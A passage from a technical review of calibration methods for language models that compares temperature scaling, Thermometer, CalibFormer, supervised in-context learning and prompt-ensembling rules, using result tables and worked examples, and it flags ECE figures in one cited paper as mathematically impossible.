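A single shared temperature removed more than half of Llama's calibration error on both MMLU and BIG-bench. Thermometer did no better than this on BIG-bench, but it did on MMLU, where its error was within two points of that from a temperature fitted to the test labels. Ordinary temperature scaling needed about 30 labelled examples per subject to match Thermometer on MMLU.

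Thermometer depends on the language model's internal representations, so it can't be used with a model available only through a commercial interface, and each new model family needs a new Thermometer. Within a family, Shen and colleagues used the temperatures predicted from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat to improve the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. Unlike Thermometer, CalibFormer needs labelled demonstrations but no access to the model's internals. Dhar and colleagues left Thermometer out of their comparison because of this difference in requirements, so no experiment shows which works better when both can be used.

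### Why temperature scaling looks better here

Zhang and colleagues concluded that temperature scaling can't easily fix miscalibration in in-context learning, yet TS-AR removed almost two thirds of Phi's calibration error. The main difference is how large the error was before scaling. With one temperature per prompt, Llama-2's average ECE on SST-2, AG's News and RTE started at 9% to 12% and ended between 7.7% and 8.7%. TS-AR's averages with random demonstrations ended in a similar range, 7.3% to 9.1%, but Phi had started at 26%. Qwen3.5-9B, which started at 10.2%, improved by only about three points. The studies use different versions of ECE, so these numbers are only roughly comparable.

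The models also make different kinds of errors. Llama-2 7B is a base model, and base models can be underconfident or biased towards one label, depending on the prompt. The newer models are instruction-tuned and answered in a chat format, which tends to make a model overconfident throughout. In one comparison from *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 6.2% as a base model and 42.1% with instruction tuning and the chat format. A single temperature is well suited to correcting such consistent overconfidence.

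The data used to fit a calibrator also matters. TS-AR is fitted to a few examples from the prompt it corrects, while two of Zhang and colleagues' three strategies shared a temperature across prompts. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured a related effect in Llama-Guard, a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. A temperature fitted to a different dataset lowered its ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while one fitted to 100 examples from the same dataset lowered it to 19.9%. Temperature scaling can therefore leave a large error in an instruction-tuned model even with suitable data.

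These explanations overlap, and nobody appears to have tested them separately. Running TS-AR on the base and chat versions of Llama-2 with the same prompts would show how much depends on the model. It would also test whether the 2024 result came partly from the fitting procedure, whose pseudocode appears to rescale probabilities, whereas TS-AR rescales log-probabilities.

### Limits

CalibFormer only works for classification, because its features require a fixed list of labels and a clear judgment of whether each earlier prediction was correct. Generation tasks such as summarization and translation have neither.

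CalibFormer can also make a well-calibrated model slightly worse. With similar demonstrations, Qwen's ECE rose from 4.3% to 6.3% on hypothetical product reviews and from 4.4% to 5.6% on medical questions. The first increase is about twice the standard deviation between runs, so with ten runs it is unlikely to be chance, although Dhar and colleagues describe such differences as generally within the standard error. TS-AR raised ECE further in the same two cases, to 7.3% and 6.3%, and both methods also raised the Brier scores. Since users can't tell in advance whether a model is already well calibrated on their task, CalibFormer may still be the safer default.

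Commercial interfaces often return probabilities only for generated text, so a prompt with eight demonstrations needs eight extra queries to recover the model's predictions on them. The experiments include only one model with such an interface, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, with five, six or eight demonstrations.

CalibFormer also has no guarantee that its confidence will be right on a new task. The usual theory assumes independent examples, but successive predictions within a prompt share much of their context. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee, but it returns a set of labels instead of a probability. *CAOS* (2026) applies it to classifiers that each use a single demonstration. Standard conformal prediction holds back some labelled examples and uses them to choose sets that contain the right label with a specified probability, such as 90%, on average over inputs. With so few labels,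 holding any back leaves even fewer for prediction, so *CAOS* combines the one-demonstration classifiers so that every labelled example contributes to both prediction and calibration.

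## Combining fine-tuning with demonstrations, and averaging over prompts

Fine-tuning and in-context learning can work together. In supervised in-context learning (supervised ICL), each training input is a complete prompt, with several demonstrations followed by one more example. Training updates the weights to make that last example's label more probable:

loss = −ln q(y | demonstrations, x)

The demonstrations come from the training set and change from step to step. At test time, the fine-tuned model again receives demonstrations before the new input.

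*On Task Performance and Model Calibration with Supervised and Self-Ensembled In-Context Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares supervised ICL with zero-shot use, ordinary ICL and template-based fine-tuning. The experiments used small training sets and Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model with fewer than a billion parameters. A later version appeared in 2025 as *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*.

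Supervised ICL might help when labels are scarce, because each example appears in many prompts. With 50 labelled examples and ten demonstrations per prompt, each example can follow about 3 × 10¹⁶ sequences of demonstrations drawn from the other 49. Li and colleagues see this as a possible form of data augmentation. But the number of labels stays the same, so the model could still memorise the 50 answers and ignore the demonstrations. Minimising the loss would then keep raising the model's confidence, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

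### Results on seven datasets

The table shows each method's score in per cent (accuracy or F1, depending on the dataset), followed by its ECE as a fraction. NLU++ contains customer requests labelled by intent, Manifestos contains statements from party programmes labelled by political topic, and Hate Speech contains online comments.

| Method | SST-2 | RTE | ANLI | SST-5 | NLU++ | Manifestos | Hate Speech |
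|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 94.7 / 0.907 | 86.6 / 0.809 | 52.3 / 0.356 | 42.0 / 0.142 | 29.2 / 0.231 | 14.5 / 0.432 | 37.1 / 0.318 |
| ICL | 95.2 / 0.915 | 88.5 / 0.815 | 52.2 / 0.351 | 37.6 / 0.183 | 40.1 / 0.129 | 13.0 / 0.476 | 40.1 / 0.271 |
| Template fine-tuning | 95.6 / 0.941 | 88.8 / 0.842 | 61.6 / 0.316 | 46.3 / 0.403 | 80.0 / 0.011 | 35.8 / 0.201 | 58.0 / 0.354 |
| Supervised ICL | 95.6 / 0.945 | 88.6 / 0.876 | 63.9 / 0.280 | 47.1 / 0.360 | 80.8 / 0.002 | 37.6 / 0.214 | 59.5 / 0.193 |

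The ECEs for SST-2 and RTE can't be right, for reasons explained below. On the other five datasets, supervised ICL scored about one or two points higher than template fine-tuning and had a lower ECE on all but Manifestos. The largest difference in ECE was on Hate Speech, but supervised ICL's result there had a standard deviation of 0.113 across runs, so that advantage is uncertain.

Compared with ICL, template fine-tuning improved calibration on Manifestos but worsened it on SST-5. On Manifestos, macro-F1 rose from 13.0 to 35.8 and ECE fell from 0.476 to 0.201. On SST-5, macro-F1 rose from 37.6 to 46.3, but ECE also rose, from 0.183 to 0.403.

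The accuracies that Li and colleagues report for ICL and supervised ICL help explain the difference. The last column is based on the assumption that all the calibration error is overconfidence.

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, ICL | 50.5% | 18.3% | 1.23 | 68.8% |
| SST-5, supervised ICL | 54.3% | 36.0% | 2.34 | 90.3% |
| Manifestos, ICL | 19.3% | 47.6% | 3.94 | 66.9% |
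| Manifestos, supervised ICL | 38.1% | 21.4% | 2.03 | 59.5% |

On SST-5, accuracy rose by only four points while confidence rose by more than 20. Assigning equal probability to the five labels would give an NLL of 1.61, which is lower (better) than the fine-tuned model's. On Manifestos, accuracy doubled and confidence fell slightly. Flan-T5 had misclassified most of the political statements with high confidence, and training corrected many of those answers.

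### Had the model seen the datasets before?

Li and colleagues suspect that the results depend on which datasets were used in Flan-T5's instruction tuning. A model that has already learned a task starts near the over-fitted state that Chen and colleagues described, where further training mainly raises the model's confidence.

The zero-shot accuracies support this. Flan-T5-large scored 94.7% on SST-2 and 86.6% on RTE, whereas LLaMA-30B, a far larger base model, scored 60.7% and 67.2% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Supervised ICL raised accuracy on SST-2 by less than half a percentage point over ICL but doubled the NLL, from 0.135 to 0.271.

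However, prior exposure explains the accuracies better than the calibration. Li and colleagues list Hate Speech among the datasets where fine-tuning improved both accuracy and calibration, but template fine-tuning raised its ECE from 0.271 to 0.354 while raising macro-F1 by 18 points.

Label bias also accounts for part of fine-tuning's advantage. Applying batch calibration to the ICL predictions raised macro-F1 on Manifestos from 13.0 to 29.2, about two thirds of the way to supervised ICL's 37.6. On SST-5 it raised the score from 37.6 to 49.8, higher than supervised ICL achieved without the correction. On Hate Speech it added only two points. These comparisons cover accuracy and F1 but not ECE, so they don't show whether the corrected predictions were better calibrated.

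### Impossible calibration errors

With ICL on SST-2, Flan-T5 had an accuracy of 95.22% and an NLL of 0.135. The NLL implies a mean confidence of at least 87.4%, so by the inequality derived earlier, ECE can be at most

(1 − 0.952) + (1 − 0.874) ≈ 0.17

The paper's table gives 0.915. Even dividing the NLL by the number of labels would only raise the limit to about 0.28.

A simpler check rules out the RTE value. The paper reports an ECE of 0.815 at 88.45% accuracy, but a two-label model with that accuracy can't have an ECE above 0.56. ECE is highest when the model gives all its right answers the minimum confidence of 50% and all its wrong ones 100%, which makes it 1 − A/2, where A is the accuracy. The SST-2 and RTE values therefore can't be ECE as Li and colleagues define it.

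One possible cause is that the calculation used the probability of the rejected label as the confidence, for example because the two labels were in reverse order. The result would then be roughly A + C − 1, where C is the true mean confidence. For SST-2, this implies a confidence of 96.3% with ICL and 98.9% with supervised ICL, consistent with the drop in reported entropy from 0.056 to 0.015. The model's confidence would then exceed its accuracy by only one and three points, respectively, on SST-2, and by five and ten points on RTE. This is a conjecture, and the documentation of the released code, cambridgeltl's *ensembled-sicl*, doesn't include how ECE is calculated.

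The claim that all four methods are miscalibrated therefore depends on the other five datasets. It holds on ANLI, SST-5, Manifestos and Hate Speech, where every method had an ECE of at least 0.14. On SST-2 and RTE, the true errors could be small, although judging by the NLL on SST-2, supervised ICL still made the probabilities worse.

The fine-tuned models look almost perfectly calibrated on NLU++, but their low ECE is a poor measure of how well they recognise intents. Supervised ICL's NLL of 0.084 implies a mean confidence of at least 92%. With an ECE of 0.002, its accuracy must also be about 92% or higher, well above its F1 score of 80.8. The gap would make sense if the model answers yes or no for each possible intent, because most of those answers are an easy "no".

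### Self-ensembling

Instead of training several models, self-ensembling gives one model several versions of the prompt and combines the answers. The versions can differ in their demonstrations, their template or both. Li and colleagues used 20 sets of demonstrations or four hand-written templates, so each prediction takes 20 or four runs of the model instead of one. They tested three ways of combining the results:

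1. The mean rule averages the label probabilities over all prompts.
2. The maximum rule takes the highest probability that any prompt gives to each label, then rescales these maxima to sum to one.
3. The majority rule adds up the probabilities behind each predicted label and picks the label with the largest total. It then averages only the prompts that chose this label.

Suppose two prompts disagree about a film review:

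| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Second prompt | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Majority | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Maximum, before rescaling | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Maximum, after rescaling | 0.58 | 0.42 |

All three rules predict positive, but with very different confidence. Under the majority rule, the second prompt's disagreement has no effect. The maximum rule lowers confidence the most because it uses the highest probability that any prompt gives each label.

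The maximum rule also lowers confidence when the prompts give the same label with different probabilities. If the second prompt had given positive 0.70 and negative 0.30, the mean and majority rules would both give positive 82.5%. The maximum rule would take 0.95 and 0.30, which rescale to 76% and 24%.

The next table shows macro-F1 in per cent and ECE as a fraction on Manifestos.

| Method and what varies | Original | Maximum | Mean |
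|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, templates | 14.5 / 0.432 | 13.7 / 0.262 | 12.9 / 0.335 |
| ICL, demonstrations | 13.0 / 0.476 | 13.5 / 0.415 | 13.5 / 0.465 |
| ICL, templates | 13.0 / 0.476 | 13.3 / 0.268 | 11.7 / 0.366 |
| ICL, both | 13.0 / 0.476 | 11.2 / 0.193 | 11.5 / 0.354 |
| Template fine-tuning, templates | 35.4 / 0.144 | 36.5 / 0.066 | 35.7 / 0.105 |
| Supervised ICL, demonstrations | 37.6 / 0.214 | 36.6 / 0.179 | 37.4 / 0.210 |
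| Supervised ICL, templates | 37.0 / 0.229 | 37.1 / 0.139 | 37.3 / 0.191 |

The maximum rule had the lowest ECE in every row. The majority rule changed ECE by less than 0.01 for zero-shot use, ICL and template fine-tuning, as expected, because it leaves out the prompts that disagree.

Varying the templates helped much more than varying the demonstrations. Averaging has little effect when the predictions barely differ, and Flan-T5's predictions seem to depend little on which demonstrations it receives, since ICL's ECE on Manifestos had a standard deviation of only 0.002 between runs.

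Li and colleagues report that self-ensembling reduced calibration error by 43% on average. On Manifestos, only the maximum rule achieved reductions of that size. It reduced ECE by 13% to 59%, while the mean rule reduced it by 2% to 27%.

A lower ECE doesn't show that the ensemble's confidence better separates correct answers from mistakes. With ICL and both kinds of variation, the maximum rule cut ECE by more than half while macro-F1 fell from 13.0 to 11.2. If accuracy stayed near 19%, mean confidence must have dropped from about 67% to 39%. A single high temperature could have lowered it as far. Unlike a single temperature, averaging lowers confidence most where the prompts disagree. This could help identify mistakes, but measuring that benefit would require a metric such as AUROC.

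### When averaging lowers confidence too far

Averaging can only lower confidence. For N prompts with probabilities p_i,

max_y (1/N) Σ p_i(y) ≤ (1/N) Σ max_y p_i(y)

The left side is the ensemble's confidence, and the right side is the average confidence of the separate prompts. They are equal only if the same label is the top choice, or ties for it, under every prompt. Averaging also tends to improve accuracy, which widens the gap between accuracy and confidence if the model is already underconfident.

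It can even make well-calibrated predictions underconfident. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive and that each of two prompts is right 80% of the time, always with 80% confidence. If the prompts make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| | Share of reviews | Confidence after averaging | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts agree | 68% | 80% | 94% |
| Prompts disagree | 32% | 50% | 50% |
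| All reviews | 100% | 70% | 80% |

Two independent predictions provide stronger evidence than one, but averaging combines them as if they were the same prediction. A single model makes many of the same mistakes across prompts, so this effect should be smaller in practice.

In this example, a temperature of 0.5 fitted to the averaged probabilities would restore perfect calibration. It would raise 80% to 94% and leave 50% unchanged. Fitting a temperature to each prompt before averaging would do nothing, because the prompts are already calibrated.

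Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, found that averaging 30 separately trained image classifiers improved calibration when the networks were overconfident and typically hurt it when they were calibrated or underconfident. Models trained with mixup tend to be underconfident, and averaging made their calibration worse. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, averaging 20 versions of a network with different parts switched off at random raised ECE from 4.9% to 9.1%.

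They recommend averaging first and then fitting one temperature on labelled validation data. With small training sets, this could halve the ECE of an ordinary ensemble. The members of their ensembles differ in weights rather than prompts, but the inequality above applies to both kinds of ensemble.

Flattening would therefore probably harm a model like LLaMA-30B on SST-2, whose confidence with one demonstration was already below its accuracy. The maximum rule could do more harm than the mean rule, since its confidence is never higher with two prompts and two labels. Li and colleagues tested only Flan-T5, which was apparently overconfident on Manifestos, so their results don't show what happens to an underconfident model.

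### Reordering the options and the demonstrations

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles*, applied prompt averaging to instruction-tuned models. Their method, CAPE, needs no training. It creates versions of a prompt by either paraphrasing the template or reordering the answer options, and it can process all the versions in one batch. They report significant improvements in calibration.

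Changing the order of the options helps because models are often biased toward a particular letter or position. For example, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 90% when it is option A and 60% when it is option B. Averaging the two gives 75%. If the bias toward A adds a constant to the log-odds, averaging the log-odds would remove it exactly and give 79%. Averaging the probabilities also reduces the bias, but makes the confidence slightly less extreme.

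A question with four options has 24 possible orders, and one with five has 120, so the compute needed to test them all grows quickly. *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (2024) reproduced the method with ten randomly chosen orders per question. The results were comparable to those of the paper's own method, and according to the paper, the two could complement each other.

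Averaging over demonstration orders takes much more computation when a model returns only text, because estimating the probabilities for each order requires many sampled answers. With ten orders and 20 samples for each, one question takes 200 answers.

With ICL, predictions can also be averaged over different orders of the demonstrations. Dhar and colleagues used five orders, which takes five runs of the model. For Phi-4-mini, the benefit was modest and varied by task. With randomly chosen demonstrations, ECE fell from 15.3% to 8.4% on hypothetical product reviews but only from 21.8% to 21.2% on medical exam questions. Averaging probably did little for the medical questions because Phi was overconfident whatever the order, which left little disagreement to average out. Dhar and colleagues tested only this model because of the extra runs and because small pilot experiments had shown no gains.

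### Many prompts or one good one

Prompt averaging has also reduced overconfidence outside ordinary classification. *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing* (2023) used automatic paraphrases of questions about 12,500 facts from Wikidata. More paraphrases gave better results and fewer confident mistakes, but overall accuracy improved only for the smaller models. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gave a fine-tuned robot-control model, OpenVLA, 20 rephrasings of each instruction. Averaging over the rephrasings lowered both ECE and NLL on all three groups of tasks, regardless of which of three prompts generated them. This suggests averaging can still help after fine-tuning, as it did for Flan-T5 on Manifestos.

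These comparisons leave open whether averaging is better than using labels to choose or recalibrate a single prompt. CAPE's experiments suggest it may not be. According to *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), tuning the temperature of individual prompts for each dataset could give a lower ECE than the CAPE ensemble without tuning. CAPE's main comparison was with the average performance of individual prompts, which is easier to beat than the performance of the best prompt.

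*Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) compares averaging over prompts with a stronger baseline than a random prompt, namely the single prompt with the highest accuracy on labelled validation data. The model judges content containing images. On one dataset, ECE was about 0.24 for a randomly chosen prompt, 0.155 for the plain average of several prompts, and between 0.122 and 0.155 for the selected prompt. The selected prompt therefore did at least as well as the average, and after selection it needs only one run per input.

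The same labels can also give each prompt a weight:

q(y) = Σ w_i p_i(y), where the weights w_i sum to one

An existing Bayesian method for learning such weights lowered ECE to between 0.120 and 0.127. A new version, which lets the weights depend on the kind of image, lowered it to between 0.107 and 0.113. Both still run every prompt on each input, and the existing method was hardly better than a well-chosen single prompt.
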